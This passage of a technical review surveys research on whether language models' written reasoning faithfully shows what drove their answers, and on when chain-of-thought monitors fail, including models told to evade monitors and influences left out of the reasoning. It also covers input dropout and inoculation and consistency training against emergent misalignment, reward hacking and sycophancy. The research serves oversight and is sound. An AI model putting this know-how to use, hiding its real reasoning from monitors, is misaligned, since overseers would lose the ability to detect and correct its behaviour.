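A single chain of thought can produce almost all of these results. Suppose a model writes 100 steps and reaches its final answer at step 45. Cutting the last 55 steps does no harm. An error at step 20 does little harm if the model can keep writing, because it can correct the error. If the experimenter changes the stated answer at the end and allows no further reasoning, a small model will probably copy the wrong answer. If all 100 steps are erased, the model has to answer in one pass, which may work well for a science question but poorly for a long calculation.

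Some of the loss from erasing the chain of thought may also be a reaction to an unfamiliar format. In the test by He and colleagues, models had to answer after a block of filler, which reasoning models rarely encounter in training, while Greenblatt gave the models ten examples that showed how to answer immediately. Neither test measured how well the same models would do after extensive practice at answering directly, which some developers provide by training models to answer both with and without a chain of thought. It is therefore unclear how much of the 52 to 60 points lost on MATH-500 is due to the problems themselves and how much is due to the models' training.

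## Whether written reasoning reveals what the model relied on

Written reasoning is *faithful* if it reports the factors that produced the answer. A model can need its chain of thought to reach an answer and still omit from it something that changed that answer. Erasing the reasoning, as in the experiments just described, therefore shows whether the answer depends on the text, but not whether the text is faithful.

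Some developers use automated monitors to read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. These monitors can easily miss an influence on the model that doesn't appear in the text.

### The hint test

The most common test of faithfulness adds an input whose influence is easy to recognise:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the question again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
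3. Keep only the cases in which the answer moved to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the reasoning in those cases mentions the hint.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and the hint changes 200 of the answers. If the reasoning mentions the hint in 50 of those 200 cases, the faithfulness rate is 25%. The other 800 cases don't count because the reasoning doesn't need to mention a hint that didn't change the answer.

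Turpin, Michael and colleagues introduced a test of whether written reasoning reveals what a model relied on in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They planted cues in prompts, such as a pattern in the positions of the correct answers. The cues swayed the models' answers, but the models' reasoning rarely mentioned them. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to models trained to reason at length. When a hint swayed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. DeepLearning.AI notes in its summary of that work, *Reasoning for No Reason*, that the models did not need to reason to use these hints, since they could copy the suggested answer.

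Later results vary widely. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open-weight models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, which changed 10,276 answers. Faithfulness rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference. The models mentioned a hint 79.4% of the time when it came from a stolen answer key, but only 35.5% of the time when it claimed they had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation.

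DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its score in Anthropic's. Young's hints were more explicit, the two studies used different criteria for what counted as a mention, and the model may have been updated between them.

### What counts as a mention

The choice of criteria alone can considerably change the measured faithfulness rate. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied three methods to the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search gave a rate of 74.4%. Having a panel of three language models judge the texts the search had missed raised it to 82.6%. Using Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the hint was a reason for the answer gave 69.7%.

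The methods disagreed most about hints from experts such as the professor. The search and panel combined gave 97.3%, while Claude gave 53.9%. A model may mention that the professor favours C but then argue for C entirely on other grounds. The ranking of models also depended on the method, and Qwen3.5-27B ranked first by one and seventh by another.

A user who sees only the final answer may learn nothing about a hint that a monitor could easily find in the reasoning. In the same experiments, a rough keyword count found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%.

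### Telling models to report hints

Models mention hints far more often when told to look for and report them. Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, compared three instructions in a study of 11 models and 9,154 trials. With an ordinary instruction to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. When told that someone was monitoring their reasoning, they mentioned it in 21.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When told to look for hints and report any they found, they mentioned it in 100%, but this fell to 85% to 90% in a later experiment with more kinds of hint.

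However, the last instruction also led to apparent reports of hints in 68.2% of 220 trials that contained none. In another experiment, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 27.7% with this instruction, and the share of answers that matched the wrong hint rose from 29.5% to 53.2%. Drawing attention to a hint may make a model more likely to follow it.

The 20.7% figure covers all trials, including those in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly, so it is not comparable with Anthropic's 25% and 39%. A keyword search identified the mentions, and nobody checked its results by hand. One of the keywords was "hint", so a model that correctly wrote that it saw no hints would have counted as reporting one. The true rate of false reports may therefore be well below 68.2%.

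Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed a hint, and they said yes in 99.4% of the ordinary trials. Mehta concludes that models notice hints and deliberately leave them out. But these answers are weak evidence that the models noticed the hint the first time, because it was still in the conversation and they could have found it when asked.

### Incomplete and unfaithful reasoning

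Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that the hint test counts incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. No readable explanation can include everything a network calculates. A text that omits one influence may still describe steps that helped produce the answer.

In one study, researchers gave hints to three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the standard test rated at least 80% of the relevant reasoning texts as unfaithful. Replacing those texts with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many of the experiments, with a maximum of 60%. The texts therefore affected some answers even though they did not mention the hint.

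Zaman and Srivastava also separated the part of a hint's effect that passes through the written reasoning from the part that reaches the answer directly. Some of the effect passed through reasoning that never mentioned the hint. For example, the professor's opinion might lead a model to write a one-sided argument for C, which might then lead it to answer C.

The paper's other evidence is less reassuring than it looks, because a monitor normally reads only the one reasoning text that led to the answer. The paper uses many texts per question to calculate the chance that at least one in a group of 16 would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor's hint, this was close to 90%, which the paper takes as a sign that texts often omit the hint because they are incomplete. But the chance would be 89% (1 − 0.87¹⁶) even if each text independently had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint.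 For hints in metadata or visual marks, generating more texts made little difference.

The distinction between incomplete and false text helps anyone who wants to know whether the stated steps are genuine. It helps a monitor less, because an incomplete text is as bad as a false one if it omits the factor the monitor is looking for.

### The argument from necessity

In the 2025 paper *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that these failures occurred on tasks the model could solve without writing, and that the text was a rationalization. If a model cannot reach its answer without writing, the necessary steps have to appear in the text, where a monitor can read them. In their experiments, models told to evade a monitor succeeded only with detailed advice or repeated attempts.

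In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni, Emmons and colleagues (2025) distinguished this necessity from propensity, a model's tendency to reason in writing even when it doesn't have to. Propensity can also help a monitor, but further training could remove it. They also warned that necessity guarantees only that some of the reasoning is written down, so the text might contain harmless steps while the incriminating ones stay internal.

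A follow-up paper, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025), used a language model to rate the reasoning behind correct answers to hard problems. The rater judged whether a person could follow the text and whether the text contained all the steps needed to reach the answer. Five reasoning models averaged at least 97% of the maximum score on the first measure and 95% on the second. These scores are encouraging, but a text can contain a complete argument for an answer and still omit the hint that led the model to look for that argument.

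In *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, Duzan and Stickland (2026) tested what happens when a model has to reason to use the hint. They asked seven models to make everyday choices, such as which airline to book, and added a passing remark that counted against the option the model had preferred. In one version, the remark stated a single fact, such as that an airline's parent company had underpaid its staff. In another, the model had to connect facts scattered through the prompt to link the airline to the offence.

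When the remark changed the model's choice, a monitor told what to look for detected the remark's influence 12% of the time with the single fact and 51% of the time with the chain. This supports Emmons's argument, but even with the chain, the monitor missed the influence about half the time.

Many earlier tests of monitors told the model to do something and hide it. Duzan and Stickland found that this case is easier for the monitor because the instruction tended to appear in the model's reasoning. The monitor caught 60% to 94% of the changes in this case. When the same influence was an ordinary part of the task, detection was 41 to 46 percentage points lower in two of their four settings.

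### The excess fraction and monitorability scores

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) answered Emmons's argument with experiments on cases where the model could not answer without writing out its reasoning. They measured the influence of an *attribute*, a piece of information such as a patient's sex, by deleting the sentence that stated it. They asked each question about a thousand times or more with and without the attribute, and counted how often the model gave a chosen target answer, such as the correct diagnosis.

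If p₁ is the share of target answers with the attribute and p₀ the share without it, the *excess fraction* is:

R = max(0, p₁ − p₀) / p₁

When the target answer is the correct one, this is the attribute's removal loss divided by the score with the attribute. If m is the share of target answers whose reasoning uses the attribute as a reason, the monitorability score is:

M = min(1, m / R)

M₀ is the score across all cases where the attribute raises the share of target answers by more than 8 percentage points. M₁ is the score across the subset of those cases where the model has less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer if it must answer immediately.

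Suppose a model gives the target answer 60% of the time with the attribute and 40% without it. In 1,000 attempts with the attribute, it gives 600 target answers, of which about 400 could have occurred anyway. The attribute must therefore have influenced at least 200 of the 600, so R = 200/600 = 1/3. If the model credits the attribute in 5% of the 600 reasoning texts, it does so in 30 when it should in at least 200, and the score is 0.05 / (1/3) = 0.15.

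R is a minimum for the share of answers that the attribute influences, because the attribute may also influence answers that the model could have reached without it. If a model always relies on a blood test when it is available, but can make the same diagnosis without it half the time, R is 0.5 although the true share is 1. Bürger and colleagues turn this into a requirement on the written reasoning by assuming that any attribute with a clear effect is important enough to mention.

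The method cannot show what caused an individual answer. In the example, nobody can tell which 200 of the 600 answers needed the attribute. Repeating a question without the attribute doesn't show whether that answer needed it, because models generate words partly at random and an answer can change between two identical requests. The usual hint test, with one run before the hint is added and one after, has the same weakness. The score compares only the two totals, so even a perfect score does not mean that the texts mentioning the attribute belong to the answers that needed it.

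The method also cannot show that an attribute had no influence. R is zero if an attribute moves 100 answers towards the target and 100 away from it. R can also be close to zero if another attribute supplies the same information, as with overlapping documents. The score has no penalty for false mentions, so a model that listed every attribute as a reason would get the highest possible score.

### Failures when the reasoning is necessary

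Bürger and colleagues' main results come from Qwen3-8B. In one task, the model chose among ten thyroid conditions given up to 22 patient attributes. Another language model labeled whether each reasoning text used an attribute or merely repeated it, and its labels matched human labels about 95% of the time on this task.

Among the cases that qualified for M₁, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct answers on average, and a field in the record called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. These are not shares of all correct diagnoses, because only cases with a clear effect qualified. The reasoning almost never gave either factor as a reason, so both scores were close to zero. In a second medical task, the reasoning also understated the influence of age and sex.

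The model may be right to use a patient's sex, since normal ranges for some blood tests could differ between men and women. But someone checking the reasoning for bias would not learn that the model had used it.

A chain of reasoning is "necessary" here if the model fails without it, even if the task could be done without one. As the networks trained on addition showed, a model may fail without its chain only because it never practised answering directly. That is enough for this argument, because a model that almost never gives an answer immediately probably did not have that answer ready before it started writing, which makes rationalization a poor explanation. In two other small models, the chain was necessary even for some ordinary hint questions, and the reasoning still mentioned the hint too rarely.

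### Four levels of necessity

Emmons's argument treats reasoning as either necessary or unnecessary. Bürger and colleagues replace this with four levels, each of which includes the conditions of the one before:

| Level | What requires written reasoning | Example: the influence of a patient's age |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The model could name the illness immediately |
| 1 | The answer | The model has to convert test results in writing, but can then take age into account in a single pass |
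| 2 | The attribute's influence on the answer | Age slightly biases many steps of the reasoning |
| 3.m | At least m consecutive passes devoted mainly to the attribute | The model has to work out at length what the patient's age implies |

M₁ establishes only Level 1. To test for Level 2, the researchers took reasoning written without the attribute and found the earliest point after which the model's preferred answer no longer changed. At that point they added the attribute to the question, kept the reasoning and the model's internal record of it fixed, and had the model answer. If the attribute could act separately from the reasoning, adding it late should have changed the answers about as much as including it from the start. For one thyroid condition, adding sex late had only about 7% of the effect of including it from the start, and adding the thyroxine field late had about 14%.

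Most of the influence therefore seems to have worked through the reasoning process, even though the text did not mention it. The evidence is not conclusive, because a late addition may have little effect when the text already points firmly to one diagnosis.

Bürger and colleagues expect monitoring to become reliable at Level 3.m if m is large enough, but they did not test this. Duzan and Stickland's chains of facts seem to come close to such a test. Most of the models had to connect six facts to link an option to the offence, and two needed chains of 15 before they had to reason in writing. The monitor still missed half of the changed choices, which suggests that m may have to be large. For the Claude models, though, the monitor saw only summaries of the reasoning, which may have left out some mentions.

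Nobody has yet measured how necessary written reasoning is for seriously dangerous behaviour. Bürger and colleagues used harmless tasks and models with at most 31 billion parameters, partly because the experiments took about 5,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. A complicated cyberattack probably requires a good deal of written planning, but a decision to give a slightly worse answer may require none, even in the middle of a long chain of thought that is otherwise necessary.

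### Testing the features behind an answer

All these tests infer a model's reasons from its inputs and outputs. In *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead examined the model's internal state using a sparse autoencoder. This second network breaks the state down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Chinese place names, and researchers can subtract it from the state.

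The model answered each question twice, once directly and once after writing its reasoning. Wang and colleagues identified the features that were active at the point of answering in both runs, removed these shared features from the direct run, and measured the effect:

Δp = probability of the answer − probability of the answer with the shared features removed

A large Δp means that the direct answer depends on features that are also active after the model has reasoned. In five models with about 2 to 9 billion parameters, removing these shared features had a substantial effect, while removing the same number of other active features had almost none. The amount of overlap alone predicted Δp poorly. Of the examples with above-median overlap, 54% had an above-median Δp, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

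In case studies, Wang and colleagues compared short descriptions of the features with the written reasoning. Some important features matched what the model had written, but others matched nothing in the text. These results agree with the behavioural tests, although an automated system wrote the descriptions and may have got some of them wrong.

The test included only questions on which the direct answer and the reasoned answer agreed. These are Level 0 cases, because the model could reach the answers without writing out its reasoning. The results therefore don't cover cases where written reasoning is necessary. Δp can also be high when the reasoning omits something that influenced the answer. If a professor's hint drives both answers through the same features, Δp will be high whether or not the reasoning mentions the professor.

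## Training with the input sometimes missing

Gangloff and Hůla eliminated their puzzle solver's shortfall by blanking out the description in half of its training examples. Researchers call this *input dropout*, or modality dropout when the missing input is a whole type of data, such as images. The procedure is simple:

1. Choose a dropout rate q, such as 0.5, and a blank to stand in for the input.
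2. For each training example, draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below q, replace the input with the blank.
3. Compare the model's output with the usual correct answer and update the weights.
4. After training, use the same blank whenever the input is missing.

When an input is removed during training, the correct answer stays the same, so the model has to find it from the inputs that remain. The idea comes from ordinary dropout, which switches off random units inside a network so that they don't rely too much on one another. *Aux-Drop* (Agarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) adapted it to data streams in which some measurements are sometimes missing. Its network links each unreliable measurement to one internal unit and switches that unit off whenever the measurement is missing, along with other units chosen at random.

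### What dropout costs a simple model

The two-input model described earlier estimates y as ax + bz. If z is missing from half the training examples, with zero in its place, training minimizes the average of two errors:

error = ½[(1 − a − b)² + a² + 0.25b²] + ½[(1 − a)² + a²]

At the lowest point, b = 0.8(1 − a) and 4a = 2 − b, so a = 0.375 and b = 0.5. The same calculation works for other dropout rates:

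| Examples without z | Weight on x | Weight on z | Error with z | Error without z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.167 | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.722 |
| 10% | 0.219 | 0.625 | 0.170 | 0.658 |
| 50% | 0.375 | 0.500 | 0.219 | 0.531 |
| 90% | 0.479 | 0.417 | 0.284 | 0.501 |

A dropout rate of 50% reduces the baseline shortfall from 0.222 to 0.031 but raises the error with z from 0.167 to 0.219. No single weight on x is best in both cases, because the best weight is 1/6 when z is present and 1/2 when it is missing. A dropout rate of 10% raises the error with z by only 0.003 and still lowers the error without z by 0.064.

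A model that is told whether z is present can avoid the compromise if it is flexible enough to use two rules. Let m be 1 when z is present and 0 when it is missing:

estimate = x/2 + m(4z/6 − x/3)

This gives x/6 + 4z/6 when z is present and x/2 when it is missing. The errors are 0.167 and 0.500, the lowest possible in each case. Adding m to the original model as a third input would not be enough, because it could only shift every estimate by a fixed amount, and the weight on x has to depend on m.

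A neural network can learn such a switch, which is probably why the puzzle solver's accuracy with the description fell by only two points. It may even detect a blank without a separate signal that the input is missing, unless the blank looks like a valid reading, as a speed of zero does.

### When no reply arrives

A very low dropout rate can be enough if the model only has to learn to continue without the input. *The Bicameral Model* randomly drops about one in 250 of the helper model's calculations during training so that the main language model doesn't wait indefinitely for a missing one. The main model still has to produce the correct answer in those examples, so it learns to make its best estimate when a result is missing.

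In the two-input model, withholding z this rarely would lower the error without z only from 0.722 to 0.719. The language model needed a much smaller change. It could already solve 36.2% of the test problems without the helper, so it mainly had to learn to stop waiting for the helper. This may explain why such rare examples worked, but they wouldn't necessarily teach a model an ability it lacks.

The researchers tried dropout rates up to 11.2%. Higher rates than the one they chose made the helper model worse, and lower rates left the main model too likely to get stuck.

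### Dropping the dominant input

Random dropout treats all inputs alike, although a model may rely heavily on one and hardly use another. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, applied dropout to whichever input was dominant. Their two-armed robot receives images from three cameras, motor-current readings and a written instruction. At each training step, the method measures how much of the network's attention goes to each input. For some of the examples in the next step, it blanks out the input that received the most attention. The dropout rate reaches 60% after a fifth of the training and returns to zero over the last fifth. A separate loss term encourages the network to spread its attention evenly.

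The researchers tested the robot on six tasks, such as closing a zipper and folding a towel, with five trials each. In the vision-loss test, all the images had a 10% chance of going blank each time the robot planned its next few movements.

| Training | Successes with images | Successes with intermittent vision loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 14 of 30 | 2 of 30 |
| Targeted dropout | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
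| Random dropout | 4 of 30 | Not tested |

Targeted dropout clearly helped the robot cope with missing images, and it did not reduce total successes when the images were present. It may still hurt performance on tasks that need precise vision. The robot trained with targeted dropout never closed the zipper, while the ordinary one closed it in three of five trials. With so few trials, chance could explain much of the variation between tasks. Unplugging a cable, for example, succeeded five times with images missing and three times with them present.

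The poor result for random dropout is only weak evidence that targeting helps, because the random version also lacked the term that rewards evenly spread attention. That term seems to have produced much of the balance. It had already brought the images' share of attention to 37% before any dropout began, and the share was again 37% at the end of training, compared with 95% in the random version. The random version also selected the written instruction for dropout in a third of the steps, compared with 5% for the targeted version, and this may have hurt its results. Shikada and colleagues plan to test the two parts of their method separately.

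### Making a shortcut unreliable

Dropout teaches a model to work without an input, but not to use the input well when it is present. In robot demonstrations, for example, the object that fills the wrist camera's view is usually the one the robot should pick up, so a robot can learn to reach for whatever object is most prominent. Occasionally blanking out the camera doesn't prevent this, because the robot can still learn it from the examples where the camera image is present.

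In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) kept every input but changed the data so that such cues were no longer enough. They inserted distracting objects into the wrist-camera images, away from the gripper's path so that the recorded movement was still correct. They added detailed descriptions of each action and object. They also included segments of random movement and failed attempts, relabelled with what the robot had actually done, such as moving an empty gripper to the left and opening it.

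Ordinary fine-tuning succeeded on 42% of 50 real pick-and-place cases, and all three changes together raised the success rate to 84%. Each change alone added 10 to 14 points. Doubling the number of ordinary demonstrations raised the rate only to 48%, and removing the wrist camera lowered it to 26%.

Training with generic image noise and dropout gave a 44% success rate. The fair comparison is with training on inserted distracting objects alone, which gave 52%. That difference is four successes in 50 and could easily be chance. A separate test with a distracting object near the wrist camera is more convincing. The robot went for the wrong object in 68% of trials after ordinary fine-tuning, 60% after training with noise and dropout, and 36% after training with inserted objects.

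A robot can also pass that test by ignoring its camera. To detect this, Liu and colleagues introduced GroundFscore, which measures how a policy's planned movement changes when an experimenter edits an input. R is the average change in response to edits that should make no difference, such as an added object off to one side, as a fraction of the size of the correct movement. S is the average fraction of the required change that the policy makes in response to edits that do matter, such as naming a different object. With both limited to the range from 0 to 1:

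score = 2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

A policy scores zero if it ignores the input (R = 0, S = 0) or reacts to everything (R = 1, S = 1). For edits to the camera images, the full method raised the score from 0.28 to 0.62. Without a wrist camera, the robot went for the wrong object in only 12% of trials, but its score was 0.16. It chose the object it had been told to pick up in only 48% of trials, compared with 90% for the robot trained with the full method.

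Across 36 trained policies, GroundFscore had a rank correlation of 0.72 with performance on tests designed to expose these shortcuts, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success. Computing GroundFscore requires no robot trials, but it does require pairs of expert recordings that start from the same position, one with the original input and one with the edited input.

### Removing labels at the end of training

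Input dropout spreads the gaps throughout training, but they can also come at the end. This is how Gao and colleagues removed the shortfall in their language model trained with web domains. They supplied the domains for the first 90% of training and plain documents for the last 10%, which they call a cooldown. These are average scores on ten benchmarks, all without domains in the test:

| Training of the 1.6-billion-parameter model | Score |
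|---|---|
| Never with domains | 55.7 |
| Always with domains | 50.3 |
| 90% with domains and 10% without, mixed throughout | 56.4 |
| First 90% with domains, last 10% without | 56.7 |

Using plain text for a tenth of the training turned the shortfall into a one-point advantage. It took 240 billion tokens of training for an ordinary model to score 56.7, and 160 billion for the model with the cooldown. The order of the plain documents made little difference: the scores differed by 0.3 points, based on one training run of each kind. The model could still benefit from domains after the cooldown. Adding a suitable one to the test questions, such as the invented address of a quiz site, raised its score to 57.2.

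The grammar study mentioned earlier, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, is a reason for caution. Its artificial texts followed one of 32 combinations of grammar rules, and up to five labels showed which rules applied. The labels were missing from half of the training examples. This training lowered the average loss only when the test also supplied the labels. Without them, some of the models were much worse at continuing a short text grammatically:

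| Labels in training | Grammatical after 5 tokens | After 10 tokens | After 25 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 83.4% | 81.6% |
| One | 80.2% | 82.0% | 88.4% |
| Three | 7.2% | 88.4% | 87.8% |
| Five | 0.0% | 74.0% | 83.0% |

The paper explains this by splitting the task into working out the rules from the text and continuing the text once the rules are known. A model trained with labels gets less practice at working out the rules. This matters little after 25 tokens, which contain plenty of clues, but it matters a lot after only five.

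The large drop in accuracy is odd because the loss at the sixth token was practically identical in all the models. Small errors may have accumulated as the models wrote out whole texts. Whatever the cause, a model trained without the labels half the time can still have a serious shortfall on short prompts that its average loss does not reveal.

The two studies are compatible. Gao and colleagues' main tests put five worked examples before each question, so their model had plenty of text from which to infer the context. A developer who uses a cooldown should also test the model on short prompts with no examples.

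### Choosing which examples keep the prompt

Randomly dropping the prompt would defeat the purpose of inoculation prompting, which uses a training prompt to contain an unwanted trait. If the prompt were missing from examples that show the trait, the model would learn to show it without the prompt. Stratified inoculation therefore changes the prompt only on clean examples, which show only the wanted trait.

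*Don't Inoculate Everything* tested this on five pairs of traits, such as French and capital letters, in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Of 5,000 training examples, 3,750 showed both traits and kept the inoculation prompt. The other 1,250 were repeats of 250 clean examples, with four kinds of prompt:

- An ordinary instruction, such as to be a supportive assistant
- An irrelevant sentence, such as a fact about snow leopards
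- An instruction to do the opposite, such as to write in lowercase
- The inoculation prompt with an order not to follow it

The ordinary and irrelevant prompts teach the model to show the wanted trait in any context. The other two teach it not to show the unwanted trait, even when the prompt resembles the inoculation prompt. With all four, the unwanted trait appeared under unrelated or merely similar prompts no more often than in a model trained only on clean data, and the wanted trait was stronger than after ordinary inoculation. Giving every clean example the same ordinary prompt restored much of the wanted trait but contained the unwanted one less well.

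The method depends on correctly identifying the clean examples, and treating a contaminated example as clean is much worse than the reverse. When the researchers deliberately put contaminated examples in the clean group, the unwanted trait spread to ordinary prompts. Keeping the inoculation prompt on clean examples did little harm, so it is safer to keep it on any doubtful example.

The exact inoculation prompt still brings out the unwanted trait. The researchers weakened this link by also pairing the prompt with some clean answers. They also tied the trait to a password that a developer could block after deployment. All five pairs of traits were easy to separate, and they did not test whether the traits would stay separate after later reinforcement learning.

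### Training with reasoning on and off

Developers can also withhold a model's written reasoning during training. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) does this for robots that reason in writing before they move. For each example, it deletes a random number of reasoning steps, from none to all, with each number equally likely. An example with six steps therefore has a one-in-seven chance of losing all of them. After training, the robot can reason first or act immediately, depending on how its output begins. According to *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026), this dropout keeps reasoning from becoming mandatory before every action. Without the dropout, inaccurate scene descriptions in the training data can also make the actions worse.

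Many language models have a similar switch. To measure what the combined training costs, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on 80,000 examples each. These are the results on MATH-500, with the average length of the output in tokens:

| Training examples | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 86.7% (4,341 tokens) | – |
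| Direct answers only | – | 53.1% (430 tokens) |
| Both | 86.1% (4,539 tokens) | 77.4% (2,971 tokens) |

With reasoning on, the combined model was almost as accurate as the specialist, although only five-ninths of its training examples contained reasoning. With reasoning off, it beat the direct-answer model by 24.3 points (a baseline shortfall of −24.3 points). That figure is misleading because the combined model had not really stopped reasoning. Its "direct" answers were seven times as long as the direct-answer model's and full of words such as "wait".

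Results on AIME24, a harder set of competition problems, support this reading. The combined model's direct answers averaged only 854 tokens, and only 5% were correct, compared with 2.3% for the specialist. With reasoning on, the combined model scored 29.3%, against 33.3% for the reasoning-only model. This gap may be real, but the set has only 30 problems.

The clearest drawback is therefore that users have less control over whether the model reasons. A user who switches reasoning off to save time on MATH-500 would still get about two-thirds as much text as with it on. Wang and colleagues reduced the problem by training first on reasoning examples and then on a mix of reasoning examples and direct answers, with different questions for each kind and a larger share of direct answers. This shortened direct answers on MATH-500 from 1,085 to 585 tokens without reducing accuracy.

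A further step is to separate the two modes inside the network. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each layer two copies of its feed-forward part, which processes each token separately, and uses one copy for each mode. The modes share the rest of the network. With reasoning off, a 4-billion-parameter model built this way scored 44.7% on AIME24, compared with 35.3% for a standard network trained on the same data. Answers shrank from 8,665 to 4,101 tokens, and accuracy with reasoning on was about the same. However, 4,101 tokens is still long for a direct answer, and accuracy on MATH-500 fell slightly, from 83.3% to 82.4%. The design also needs more memory than a standard network, though less than two complete models.

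Developers disagree about whether one model should have both reasoning and non-reasoning modes. *TACLer* (2026) argues that the modes help each other, because a model that has learned to reason at length can compress what it learned into shorter answers. But the Qwen team, which had combined the modes in April 2025, released a separate model for each that July, as Willison noted in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507* (2025).

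### Choosing a method

The methods differ in what they require and in what they give up:

| Method | What it requires | What it may sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Random input dropout | A recognisable blank and a suitable dropout rate | Some accuracy when the input is present |
| Targeted dropout | A measure of which input dominates | Possibly precision on tasks that need that input |
| Edited inputs, as in PerturBot | Edits that leave the correct action unchanged, detailed captions and recordings of failures | Practice at working with no input at all |
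| Cooldown | Control over the last part of training | Possibly accuracy on short prompts |
| Stratified inoculation | Some examples that are clearly free of the unwanted trait | Safety under the exact training prompt |
| Reasoning on and off | Many examples of both kinds | Short direct answers, or extra memory to preserve them |

Random dropout is the natural first choice for an input that may disappear, because it needs no new data. However, it does not prepare a model for an input that is present but wrong. The robot policies described earlier could cope with a black camera image and still fail when the camera froze, so training examples should imitate the failures engineers expect.

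The best time in training to leave the input out is less clear. Gao and colleagues ended training without the optional input. Shikada and colleagues ended with every input present, and their robot still coped when images went missing. A developer who adds a later training stage with the input always present should measure the shortfall again, because that stage could bring the dependence back.

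## Limiting how much an input can change the output

Input dropout trains a model to find the right answer when an input is missing. Another approach penalizes the difference between the model's outputs with and without the input. Zhou and colleagues, who had shown that a newly learned fact can depend on the text before it, used this approach in COIN, a method for teaching a model facts from a passage. At each point in the passage, the model predicts the next token twice, once from all the preceding text and once from only the last k tokens. The penalty grows with the difference between the two predictions.

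COIN measures the difference with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If P is the prediction from the full text and Q the prediction from the last k tokens, then:

KL(P, Q) = sum over all possible tokens of P × ln(P/Q)

The divergence is zero when the predictions are identical. If "yes" has a probability of 60% under P and 50% under Q, and "no" is the only alternative, the divergence is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.5) = 0.02 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The complete training loss has three parts:

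loss = prediction loss + α × alignment penalty + β × weight-change penalty

The prediction loss prevents the model from satisfying the alignment penalty by making two identical but useless predictions. The weight-change penalty protects what the model has already learned about other subjects.

After ordinary fine-tuning, ROUGE scores for facts late in a passage were 41.8% lower than for the first fact. With COIN they were 22.9% lower, so the method removed 45.2% of the decline. The paper also gives two figures for the overall gain in editing success over ordinary fine-tuning, both for Llama 3 on the UnKEBench benchmark. ROUGE precision rose 25.6%, from 31.5 to 39.6, and the F1 score, which also counts how much of the correct answer the model gave, rose 23.6%, from 36.0 to 44.5. In the other five comparisons, F1 rose by 9% to 16%.

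The alignment penalty accounts for only part of the improvement on UnKEBench. Used alone, it raised F1 from 36.0 to 39.2, while the weight-change penalty alone raised it to 40.7. On another benchmark, the alignment penalty alone produced most of the gain. A weakness of the alignment penalty is that some predictions need distant text, such as the name that a pronoun refers to. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the fixed window explains why some of the decline remained.

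### Consistency training

Consistency training applies the same idea to whole prompts. Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, used it to repair a weakness of inoculation prompting, which is that the unwanted behaviour often returns when the training prompt does. They started with models that had already learned from harmful advice under an inoculation prompt:

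1. Ask the model about 200 questions without the prompt and save its answers.
2. Put the inoculation prompt in front of the same questions.
3. Train the model to give the saved answers anyway.

In a blog post about the experiment, Gautam and Shah report that three models trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports gave misaligned answers 28.9% to 40.4% of the time when the inoculation prompt was restored, and almost never after the repair. Training on 200 ordinary instructions instead of the repair data removed only part of the misalignment. The repair also worked for reworded and indirect versions of the prompt, which produced misaligned answers at most 3% of the time. However, a prompt telling the model to be malicious and evil still produced more misalignment in models trained on bad medical or financial advice.

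The method copies whatever the model does without the prompt, so it helps only if that behaviour is good. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested seven kinds of consistency training on 108 models that they had deliberately taught to misbehave. Some methods compare two versions of a prompt, while others have the model choose or revise its own answers. The training generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with a user's mistakes. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of runs reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani explain these results by proposing that consistency training weakens behaviour that varies between versions of a prompt and reinforces behaviour that stays the same. However, fine-tuning on a model's own answers, without selecting for consistency, produced much of the reduction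 in reward hacking and emergent misalignment.

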